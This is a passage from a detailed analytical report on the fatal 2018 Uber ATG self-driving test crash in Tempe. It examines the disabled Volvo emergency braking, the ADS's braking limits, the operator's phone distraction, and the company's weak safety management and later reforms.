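Even the full set of changes would have helped much less than recognizing the danger sooner. The ADS could have stopped the car within both of its limits until about 2.2 seconds before impact, but at that point it was still predicting that Herzberg would travel along the next lane.

Two experts made similar estimates from the preliminary report in May 2018 and got different answers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, told Jalopnik that braking at 6.5 m/s² over about 25 meters would have reduced the impact speed to 15 mph. Humphreys, of the Radionavigation Laboratory, calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds. The answers seem to differ because Smith fixed the braking distance and Humphreys fixed the time. Braking at 6.5 m/s² for 1.3 seconds does slow a car from 43 to 24 mph,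 but a braking car travels less far in that time, so it would not yet have reached Herzberg and would have kept slowing. Smith's method is the right one for estimating impact speed, though neither estimate includes the jerk limit.

The difference between 35 and 17 mph could easily have determined whether she lived. Jalopnik cites a 2011 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study of American crashes, which found that a pedestrian's risk of death was 45 percent at 40 mph and 4 percent at 15 mph. These averages can't show what would have happened to one person.

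Slowing down would also have given Herzberg more time to get across. If the car had slowed at a constant 7 m/s², it would have reached her path about 0.4 seconds later, and at her walking pace she would have been more than 2 feet farther on. Since the right side of the car's front struck her, the car might then have hit her only a glancing blow, or even missed her.

### Why Volvo's brakes were off, and whether they would have worked

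ATG switched off Volvo's systems because they could conflict with its own, not because of false alarms. According to both companies, Volvo's radars and the ones ATG had added used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the module that controlled the brakes to choose between the AEB and the ADS if both sent it braking commands. Volvo therefore gave ATG access to its systems so that they would switch off automatically when the ADS engaged. Volvo's systems worked normally when a person was driving.

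This was public knowledge within days of the crash. Transport Topics' *Uber Disabled Volvo's Safety System Before Fatality, Aptiv Says* carried a statement from Aptiv, which supplied the radar and camera for Volvo's system.

The NTSB said ATG disabled Volvo's AEB because of technical complexities, but found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo's AEB could brake with full force, and would brake even if it could only reduce the speed of an impact. The ADS could do neither. The test car therefore had weaker emergency braking when the ADS was driving than when a person was.

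Volvo's system also had its own radar, camera and software, which made it valuable as a defence. The ADS's hard braking depended on the same perception that had gone wrong several seconds earlier, but a mistaken label in the ADS would not have affected Volvo's system.

For the investigation, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded. Its engineers knew the car's position and speed, and they simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and angle slightly. The system identified her as on a collision path at 50 meters (164 feet). It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 versions. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

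The simulated brakes came on only 0.2 seconds before the ADS registered an emergency, so most of Volvo's advantage came from its system being free to brake. The earlier warning might also have helped, since it would have sounded about 1.5 seconds before the operator looked up.

These results call for caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's published limits also raise doubt. It covered pedestrians and cyclists only when the car was traveling at up to 43 mph. According to the ADS's data, the car was going 44.6 mph when the simulated warning sounded and about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began. Jalopnik placed the car within the limit using the preliminary report's figure of 43 mph at first detection, which the NTSB later revised to 44.3. The excess is small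 and the limit may be a rounded number, but the NTSB does not explain how the simulation handled speeds above it. The system could also reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43.6 mph, that would leave an impact at about 14 to 16 mph, not below 10.

Track tests ease some of these doubts. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed toward a motorized dummy crossing the road with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. *Reality check* (2018), a special issue from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, reports that Thatcham ran the test in the dark. This is the best evidence that Volvo's real sensors could handle such a scene and that the system still worked at that speed.

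Other tests were less like the crash. IIHS found that an XC90 was very good at avoiding pedestrians at 35 mph on the IIHS track. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, found that another Volvo model with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. By the stopping-distance formula, a car going 43.2 mph needs about 36 percent more room to stop than one going 37 mph.

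Mobileye, whose chips Volvo's system used, ran its software on the video that police had released. The software detected Herzberg one second before impact, Transport Topics reported. That is later than in Volvo's simulation, but the video was dark and of poor quality, and the software had no radar data.

David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, concluded that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash", while the NTSB wrote that it "might have". A much slower impact seems very likely, since the simulation, the Thatcham test and the arithmetic all support it. A complete miss is less certain, because it would have required Herzberg to keep walking at the same pace for a few more tenths of a second. Jake Fisher, who directed car testing at Consumer Reports, similarly told Jalopnik that at that speed the system would not necessarily have prevented the crash but would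 have made it less severe.

### What ATG changed by December 2018

Both obstacles to using Volvo's brakes were gone nine months after the crash. ATG moved its own radars to a frequency at which they still worked but no longer interfered with Volvo's. It also worked with Volvo on a rule that determines, depending on the circumstances, which system prevails when both command the brakes. ATG could therefore leave Volvo's systems on when it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December. The Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) described the AEB as a backup to the self-driving controls.

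The speed of the repair suggests that the incompatibility came from how ATG had set up its test cars rather than from a basic limit of the technology. The fix may still have been expensive or hard to find. ATG had stopped all testing on public roads in the meantime, and the NTSB notes that the company had planned some of its technical changes before the crash, but does not identify which ones. Still, ATG could have solved these problems before it put cars on Mill Avenue.

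ATG also rewrote the ADS's emergency rules. It shortened the period of action suppression step by step, watching the effect, and then removed it. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed the ADS to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. The NTSB mentions no change to the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². If that limit stayed the same, the new rules would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph, even if the ADS had recognized the emergency no earlier than it did.

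ATG reported that false alarms had not increased as a result. This weakens its original reason for suppressing the brakes, but only somewhat, because the software had improved in other ways and the tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Unnecessary braking is less dangerous at that speed, and stopping in time is much easier. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 meters (29 feet) from 25 mph, compared with 29 meters (95 feet) from 45 mph.

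## Why did the person in the driving seat not intervene?

ATG relied on the vehicle operator to handle emergencies. With the ADS's hard braking restricted and Volvo's AEB off, only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have stopped the car in time, and she was looking down. A cabin camera recorded the direction of her gaze but not what she was looking at. Investigators and her lawyers later disagreed about what it was.

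### Where she was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB found that Vasquez spent 34 percent of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. It came on her first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

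In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times, about once every 8 seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final one began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

Tempe police reviewed the video separately and got somewhat different numbers. They counted 204 downward looks over 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, reported that police found she looked up only half a second before impact, while the NTSB's estimate is about one second. She could not have stopped the car in either amount of time.

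Vasquez did respond when prompted, but no alert came in time for her to act before the collision. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert because it was about to disengage. She took control three seconds later, logged the event on the car's tablet and re-engaged the ADS ten seconds after that.

### What she was looking at

Records from the streaming service Hulu show that Vasquez's account played the television singing contest *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. The cabin video shows her taking a phone from a backpack while the car was still in ATG's garage and putting it at the bottom of the center console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. NTSB investigators found a slot there that could hold a phone upright, facing the driver. The video does not show whether she used the phone.

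According to Phoenix New Times, Vasquez told the police she had not been using either of the two phones she had with her. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data show that she did not touch it after re-engaging the ADS, and it displayed nothing that required her to. She could have looked at it without touching it, but the NTSB found that she was looking lower, where the phone was.

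Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), gave another account in *Demand For Dismissal*, in which they asked prosecutors to drop the criminal case against her. They wrote that she was only listening to the show, over the car's Bluetooth audio. They said that her personal phone, which had the Hulu app, was on the passenger seat, and that the phone near her right knee was her work phone. Uber, they wrote, required operators to monitor a constant stream of messages on that phone in the workplace app Slack. They identified the phones in the video by their cases, one gold and one black, which they said anyone could tell apart.

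This account has some support. The Hulu records establish that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it, and the NTSB's description of the video mentions only "a cell phone". The Slack duty is also plausible. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background paper for the investigation, lists communicating with the operations base among the second operator's tasks. ATG had abolished that position by the time of the crash, so somebody presumably had to take over the task.

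The lawyers' version is also open to doubt because it differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB. It puts the phones in different places and says she was looking at Slack rather than the tablet. The letter does not identify any message that arrived in the seconds before the crash. The police also reported, as Sperling wrote, that she appeared to "smirk or laugh" while looking down, though someone listening to a show might do that too. The evidence favors the view that she was watching the show, but less decisively than the NTSB's statement of probable cause suggests.

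It is disputed whether the operator was watching television or reading Slack messages, but either way she was looking at a phone for much of the drive. The dispute matters mostly for what it implies about ATG. Watching television would have broken a rule, but if she was reading messages that she had to monitor, ATG had given the only person responsible for emergencies a second job that took her eyes off the road.

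### How long an attentive operator would have had

Investigators first had to establish whether a watchful driver could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, under the same street lighting, a police officer drove the test car toward a colleague who stood at the median edge of the road in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The test was easy because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. But NTSB investigators who were there found the road much brighter than it appears in the car's video, and nothing blocked the view.

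The difference matters because many people judged the crash by the video. If a driver could not have seen Herzberg until she appeared in the video, about two seconds before impact, even a very alert driver would have struggled to stop.

The NTSB calculated how soon a driver would have had to brake to stop in time, measuring from two moments. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the automated driving system first detected the pedestrian. The car was then finishing a long curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car entered the straight and the pedestrian was within the area a driver normally scans. A driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first moment or 1.9 seconds of the second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had "2 to 4 seconds" to notice the pedestrian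 and start to respond.

These figures, which place the last chance to brake about 2 seconds before impact, seem to contain a mistake. The NTSB states that the car, braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph, would take 2.1 seconds to stop, and it appears to have subtracted this from the time left before impact. But the 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are for a car that barely slowed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The correct method is to compare the distance needed to stop with the distance left.

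By the stopping-distance formula, a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) needs about 70 feet. Without braking, it covers those 70 feet in:

70 ÷ 64.5 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The last chance to brake therefore came about 1.1 seconds before impact, and the operator had roughly a second longer than the NTSB calculated.

| | NTSB | Using distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment to brake fully | About 2 seconds before impact | About 1.1 seconds before impact |
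| Time available after entering the straight | 1.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Time available after the ADS detected her | 3.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

A driver who braked at the last moment given by the NTSB would have stopped about 60 feet short of Herzberg. The corrected figures leave out the time the brakes take to reach full force. Including it would reduce them by a few tenths of a second.

The police calculation fits the corrected version better. The Los Angeles Times reported that the police estimated Vasquez could have reacted 143 feet before impact and stopped 42.6 feet short of it. A car travelling at 44 mph covers 143 feet in a little over 2 seconds. By the NTSB's estimate, a driver who reacted then could barely have stopped in time. The police allowed about 100 feet for the stop, 30 more than full braking requires, so they probably included a delay or assumed gentler braking.

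The extra second strengthens the NTSB's conclusion. American road designers commonly allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice something unexpected and brake. A driver who took that long would have braked too late with 1.9 seconds available, but just in time with 2.8.

However, the NTSB modeled an attentive driver, and Vasquez was supervising a self-driving car. Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor who sees someone walking into the road has to judge whether the car is about to brake before doing so herself. The NTSB notes that ATG expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. Operators, including Vasquez, also told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the ADS was driving. An attentive operator might therefore have waited a moment to see how the car would react. This hesitation could have used up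 much of the extra second, though with her foot above the brake, as ATG required, she could have responded faster than most drivers once she had decided to brake.

Vasquez probably would still have prevented the death. Even braking too late to stop would have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. But Vasquez looked up at about the moment when stopping became impossible, even for someone who reacted instantly. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

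### Complacency or a choice?

The NTSB considered her distraction typical of automation complacency, a view it based on several decades of research, much of it associated with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. Researchers have found poor monitoring of automation in air traffic control, aviation crashes and laboratory simulations, and the NTSB itself found it in the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket. The problem tends to be smaller when the task is simple.

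*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports one of the best-known experiments the NTSB cites. Volunteers at a simulated cockpit kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel tanks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout caught only about a third of the missed faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all of the missed faults.

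The last result complicates the NTSB's argument. ATG wanted its operators to do little except watch, and people in the experiment did that well, but they monitored badly when other tasks competed for their attention. In Tempe the competing task was on a phone, and the experiment cannot explain why the operator was using it.

But the volunteers worked in short sessions and saw a fault every few minutes. Vasquez had spent 152 hours supervising the ADS, and life-threatening failures must have been very rare. Research on long watches suggests that attention declines in those conditions even when a person has only one task. The experiment may therefore make solitary monitoring look easier than it is on a quiet road at night.

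In their report, the police instead blamed her "disregard for her assigned job function", according to the television station ABC10. The timing lends this some support. Hulu began streaming at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and she had put the phone in the console before that. So if she was watching the show, she did not turn to it out of boredom after half an hour of driving. The NTSB itself described the 26.5-second glance as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

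Still, a deliberate act can result from complacency. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked in a statement attached to the report why anyone would behave this way, and noted that the operator had already completed the route 73 times without mishap. Someone who has watched a car drive itself safely for months may decide that it does not need watching. This is the most plausible version of the NTSB's claim, and it can be true even if she chose not to watch the road.

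In *Death By Uber 4*, the human factors consultant Green rejects "automation complacency" as a piece of folk psychology that locates the fault in the operator's head. Green argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine laps, so it makes no sense for the NTSB to name the operator as the probable cause. The criticism of the NTSB's ranking of causes is fair, but "inevitable" overstates the case. Fading attention might explain missing a pedestrian while facing the road, but not keeping a show running on a phone for the entire drive, if that is what she was doing.

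Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, so Vasquez was clearly not unique. The true number was probably higher, because ATG seldom checked. But ATG kept records of checks only when it found a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of operators used their phones. The NTSB's claim is well supported if it means that people supervise reliable automation poorly, but the evidence doesn't show that operators typically do what Vasquez did.

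The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem was a deliberate violation, ATG needed clear rules, a good chance of catching offenders and consistent penalties. It could also have kept personal phones out of the cars. If the problem was a predictable decline in monitoring, replacing the operator would have achieved little, because the next one would have had the same job. ATG would have needed shorter stints, a second person, earlier warnings from the ADS, and brakes that did not depend on a human. A company that cannot tell which explanation applies should adopt both sets of remedies, and some measures, such as monitoring operators' gaze, help in either case.

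### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, every test car carried two operators. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on anything unusual. According to the NTSB background paper, the second operator also called out road signs, helped navigate and watched for abnormal driving by the car. Vasquez was trained in both roles.

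ATG phased out the second operator in September and October 2017, and Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Operators now logged each event with one or two touches on a tablet at the center of the dashboard. ATG told the NTSB that the tablet made logging simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car let it put more cars on the road.

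The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work but found that the change left the remaining operator with more to do. She now had to look away from the road to log events, which the driver had not needed to do before. After an operator took over from the ADS, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds for her to record how serious the event was. ATG told operators to respond only if possible, but the icons still gave them a reason to look at a screen just after taking control.

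The tablet also made it normal for operators to look down and to the side. Anyone who saw an operator do this could assume she was working, and Vasquez explained her own glance that way.

The NTSB described the second operator as another chance to notice a hazard and as a reminder to the driver of her duties. The first benefit may have been limited, because a tagger with a laptop might also have been looking at a screen in those few seconds, or might only have been able to shout a warning.

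The reminder to the driver may have mattered more, because few people would watch a television show on the job for 40 minutes with a colleague sitting next to them.

Landsberg saw "complacency" in the company too, and thought ATG dropped the observer because the tests were going so well. ATG's stated reason was to put more cars on the road. Both could be true, since a company is more likely to cut supervision when it thinks the machine needs little of it.

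### The video that nobody watched

ATG's written policy banned hand-held devices but allowed mounted, hands-free ones for official duties such as navigation. Posters by the drivers' lounge also discouraged phone use with the slogan "It can wait". Vasquez's training covered the policy, and she signed a general agreement to follow ATG's procedures, but ATG had no record that she had acknowledged the phone policy itself. Her lawyers claim that Uber also encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert. If so, ATG had recognized that the job was dull and responded by encouraging entertainment in the car.

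A camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video. They usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. ATG encouraged operators to report one another, which could work while they rode in pairs. Removing the second operator left no colleague in the car to see violations, which weakened the reporting that prompted video reviews.

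Penalties were inconsistent as well. ATG classed phone use while operating a test car as a critical violation, punishable by dismissal. Of the 18 operators it caught, it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

Investigators found no sign that anyone at ATG had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, most of which she had spent working alone. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

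A supervisor could have checked the operator's attention quickly. She looked down nearly eight times a minute in the last three minutes of the drive, so a supervisor who watched any one of those minutes would have had reason to ask questions. A check before the crash would have helped only if she had behaved similarly on earlier drives, which the published evidence does not establish.

### Two operators again, and a chime

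When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in every car and renamed them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The other handled the tablet and served as a second lookout. ATG limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, whereas before the crash it had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a mandatory break only after 4.5. It also now required operators to sign the phone policy separately.

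ATG also installed a camera system that monitors the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

Whether the chime alone could have saved Herzberg depends on how long "several seconds" is. Vasquez looked down 6 seconds before impact, and the last chance to stop came about 1.1 seconds before impact. A chime after 3 seconds would have left her 1.9 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake, which is enough for a fairly quick driver, but a chime after 4 seconds would have left only 0.9 seconds, which is too little.

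The system would more likely have helped earlier in the drive. The 26.5-second glance on the first lap would have set off the chime and alerted a supervisor more than 20 minutes before the crash. If the operator had known this would happen, she might also have left the phone in her bag.

Gaze monitoring works best against the kind of distraction the camera recorded in Tempe. It cannot detect an operator who faces the road but has stopped paying attention, which is the failure one would expect from research on long watches. To guard against that failure, ATG still depended on the second operator, the shorter stints and the restored automatic brakes. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the gaze alerts only "begin" to address the weaknesses in ATG's oversight.

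## What was wrong with the way Uber managed the risk of its road tests?

ATG had a rule against phones, a drug-testing policy and a camera in every car, but it seldom checked whether anyone followed the rules. The NTSB attributed this to an inadequate safety culture. To show what was missing, it compared ATG with a safety management system (SMS), a formal, company-wide process for managing risk, best known from aviation. The four parts of an SMS are safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

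### ATG against the four parts of an SMS

Safety policy defines who is responsible for safety and how they are supposed to ensure it. ATG had no formal safety plan and no division for operational safety. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager. These jobs can conflict, because a safety manager sometimes has to stop road tests that a head of operations wants to run.

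Uber disputed part of this finding. According to the news site techyes (2019), it acknowledged having no formal safety plan but argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together amounted to one. ATG also had a technical team for system safety. Its main gap was that no one worked full-time on the safety of daily test operations, including the operators' work and supervision.

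According to the NTSB background paper on ATG's operations, Uber relied on its eight core values, rather than a plan, to guide safety. None of them mentions safety. One encourages "bold bets" and adds, "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." That may be good advice for people who design apps, but when a company tests cars on public roads, its failures can harm other people.

Risk management, the part of an SMS that bears most directly on Herzberg's death, means identifying hazards and deciding what protection each one requires. By March 2018 ATG had switched off Volvo's AEB during tests, restricted the ADS's emergency braking and removed the second operator. It had a separate reason for each decision, but all three made safety depend more on the remaining operator. The NTSB considered the removal of the second operator especially significant because ATG's technical choices had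 already weakened other protections. Its report describes no assessment of the combined effect of the three changes. In an emergency like the one in Tempe, nothing would have stopped the car if the only operator looked away, and a working SMS would have required someone to consider that possibility.

Assurance means checking that the protections work. ATG rarely reviewed its cabin videos and neglected its drug tests. Its policy required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. But the NTSB background paper found that only employees who had started by May 2017 took the pre-employment test. Vasquez joined in June and never took a drug test for ATG, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene.

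The NTSB ruled out drugs as a factor in Vasquez's driving and cited the missing tests only as evidence of how ATG treated its own rules. This seems reasonable, because a company that lets a required test lapse for ten months is unlikely to be checking things that are harder to see, such as where its operators are looking.

Promotion covers training and communication, and ATG did better here. Its operators trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course. Each shift included a briefing and ended with a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes. But ATG put its phone and disciplinary rules in a general policy booklet instead of having employees sign for each one. Its only communication about fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished.

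Several of these shortcomings probably made no difference in Tempe. The NTSB found no sign that Vasquez was tired, and a separate signature on the phone policy would hardly have changed her behavior, since she knew about the ban. Two others matter much more for explaining the death. ATG does not seem to have assessed the combined risk of its decisions, and it did not check whether its operators were watching the road.

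### What ATG could have known

ATG knew that its cars would meet jaywalkers, and its training course used motorized dummies to simulate them. ATG was training its operators for a hazard that its software handled poorly, which is the best evidence that it could have foreseen this kind of crash.

ATG was also familiar with the place, and its cars had recorded video throughout their roughly 50,000 laps. In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of this stretch of Mill Avenue, which had no sidewalk. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, but ATG could have made a similar count from its own recordings.

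ATG limited its tests by speed, type of road and weather, but not by time of day. Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, pointed out that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen between intersections. He called the crash "predictable except for the exact time and place". His description fits the general type of crash, but not the particular sequence of changing labels and suppressed braking that led to it.

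ATG's experience on the route may have been falsely reassuring. In ten years, no pedestrian had been hurt in a recorded crash on this part of the road, and the fleet had completed its 50,000 laps without killing anyone. But fatal crashes are so rare that this says little about the risk. At 11.2 miles a lap, the distance was:

50,000 × 11.2 = 560,000 miles

Sumwalt told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is about one death for every 88 million miles. A fleet 100 times as deadly as the average would cause one death every 880,000 miles. Over 560,000 miles, its expected number of deaths would be:

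560,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 0.64

If such deaths occur at random, the chance of having none is e^(−0.64), or about 53 percent. Even a fleet that dangerous would be slightly more likely than not to complete the 50,000 laps without a death. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes highways and many other kinds of driving, but it shows why a developer cannot rely on the absence of deaths over this distance to show that its cars are safe.

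### The 37 earlier incidents

Over the previous year and a half, ATG had recorded 37 incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped test car. IEEE Spectrum attributes all 37 incidents to the 40 cars in Tempe, but the NTSB doesn't limit them to one city.

The list is weak evidence that ATG ignored a known danger to pedestrians, since none of the test cars on it hit a person. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, readers cannot tell from the total whether they crashed unusually often.

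The two remaining incidents are more informative. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the other, a test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out of the bicycle lane into the car's path. The software failed to avoid the bollard and the operator did not prevent the collision, as happened again in the fatal Tempe crash. The NTSB gives too little detail to show whether the causes were similar. Even so, the bollard collision was a reason to ask how reliably an operator would catch the software's mistakes.

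A list of collisions also leaves out near misses. ATG asked its operators to log occasions when the ADS reacted incorrectly to something it should have been able to handle. ATG could have searched those logs for people crossing away from crosswalks to learn how often its software misjudged them. The NTSB report does not mention any such search.

### A warning five days earlier

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing-operations group, sent an email to the head of ATG, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. He also warned that operators were poorly trained and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. Fortune (2018)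 quoted him as saying that the division needed to work on "a culture rooted in safety".

Miller's email leaves little doubt about what he told his superiors, but it is harder to establish whether he was right. Fortune reported that The Information had verified his claims with current and former employees, though the available accounts do not name those employees. According to Gizmodo Australia, Miller was also about to leave for another job, which may have made him freer to speak or less careful about being fair.

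Some of Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's records. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports his complaint that a car was damaged almost every other day in February, and that Uber's vehicles were hitting something once every 15,000 miles. At that rate, the cars would have hit something about 37 times on the Tempe loop alone. The NTSB's list for the whole period includes only two cases in which a test car hit something. Miller was probably counting incidents that the list excludes, such as damage during manual driving. He may also have included small scrapes, since ATG's disciplinary rules used hitting a curb as their example of a minor infraction. ATG's records may also have been incomplete.

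According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and that ATG had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk. The takeover rate complicates the NTSB's account of automation complacency, because an operator who had to intervene every few minutes would have been reminded often to pay attention. But many takeovers may have been for awkward driving rather than danger, and on the night of the crash Vasquez had gone 19 minutes without one.

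Uber's reply, quoted by MyJoyOnline, did not settle these questions. The company said its team was focused on returning to the road "safely and responsibly" and that it had every confidence in the team's work.

Five days was too short to rebuild a safety program, so the crash does not show that executives had dismissed Miller's advice. But they could have stopped the tests while they looked into his claims. ATG was able to ground its whole fleet the day after Herzberg died. The email also shows that a manager could recognize serious weaknesses in the operators' work before anyone was killed. Under Reason's theory, a latent condition that a company could have fixed must be recognizable before the accident.

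### Evidence of commercial pressure

The documents contain less evidence about commercial pressure. The clearest sign is that ATG said using one operator per car let it put more cars on the road. The division had also grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years. In Tempe, 16 supervisors oversaw 254 operators, or about 16 each, so regular video checks would have been a lot of work.

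ATG also used its tests to promote the technology. The NTSB background paper lists the operators' duties as including demonstrating the technology's safety and reliability and acting as an "ambassador" to the public. Operators had carried Uber customers in the test cars until November 2017, when ATG ended the rides to concentrate on development. That decision suggests ATG was willing to give up some publicity, though it also moved to one operator per car that same season.

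A wish for smoother rides could also have influenced the software. The NTSB notes that the ADS was designed to move smoothly, and a low limit on jerk helps it do so. But ATG said it withheld the brakes because of false alarms, and braking suddenly for no reason is unsafe as well as uncomfortable.

This evidence shows that a fast-growing division wanted to test more with fewer people in each car, but not that anyone knowingly accepted a higher risk of death to meet a target. The NTSB did not list commercial pressure among the causes.

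### The reviews and the reorganization

Some recommendations from ATG's internal audit after the crash imply weaknesses that the crash alone would not have revealed. The audit advised ATG to "consistently require" software to pass offline and track tests before road testing, so ATG had apparently not always done so. It also recommended a formal review of changes to the operators' display before they reached the whole fleet. The lack of such a review may have mattered a great deal, because ATG had justified removing the second operator partly by introducing a new tablet.

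Uber also commissioned an outside review from the law firm LeClairRyan, which published it on 30 October 2018, according to Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* describes the reviewers as lawyers with experience at federal transport agencies, who drew heavily on aviation. They recommended a safety management system (SMS), a senior manager for operational safety and better ways for employees to give feedback. They also advised managers to keep a complete and current job description for every position. Although Uber paid for the review, its recommendations were specific and largely agreed with the NTSB's later findings.

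ATG then created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. It moved operational safety and training out of the operations department and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. This removed the conflict between the head of operations' two jobs. ATG also allowed any employee to report a safety concern and request a halt to testing, which would have given someone like Miller a formal option beyond sending an email.

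Uber described its new approach in a safety report in November 2018. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman welcomed the report's attention to safety culture and operator training. He was less satisfied with the technical side, noting that Uber mentioned some external technical safety reviews but no recent ones.

When NTSB investigators visited in May 2019, the SMS was still "in its infancy", and ATG did not expect to complete it until 2024. The NTSB recommended that ATG complete it. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reports that Uber's August 2020 update to its safety report included new safety management procedures, an independent advisory board and a public framework for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

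That December, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The sale closed the following month, about three years before the SMS was due to be finished. The NTSB's summary of the case lists the recommendation but not what became of it.

### Is "safety culture" a cause or a label?

The NTSB presented ATG's inadequate safety culture as the source of its other failings. This claim is hard to test, partly because experts do not agree on what safety culture is. The NTSB defines it as values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies. It also cites a well-known definition from a British nuclear safety committee, which adds "patterns of behaviour". If behavior is part of the culture, saying that a bad culture caused bad behavior explains very little.

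The NTSB's own definition avoids this problem by leaving behavior out, but the agency's evidence is mostly about behavior. The NTSB argued that ATG's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy indicated an inadequate safety culture, and then that this culture had led to poor oversight of operators. The report contains little independent evidence of what ATG's managers valued or believed. An investigator can reason this way after almost any accident, because every organization has rules it does not enforce.

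The idea of a shared cause can still be useful if it predicts failures beyond the ones that suggested it. In late 2017, an auditor could have found the lapsed drug tests in ATG's records and suspected that the company was neglecting other checks on its operators. The auditor would have been right, since supervisors rarely watched the videos. Miller's claim that nobody promptly investigated some incidents would fit the same pattern. An auditor who saw the lapsed tests as an isolated mistake would have had no reason to expect other failures.

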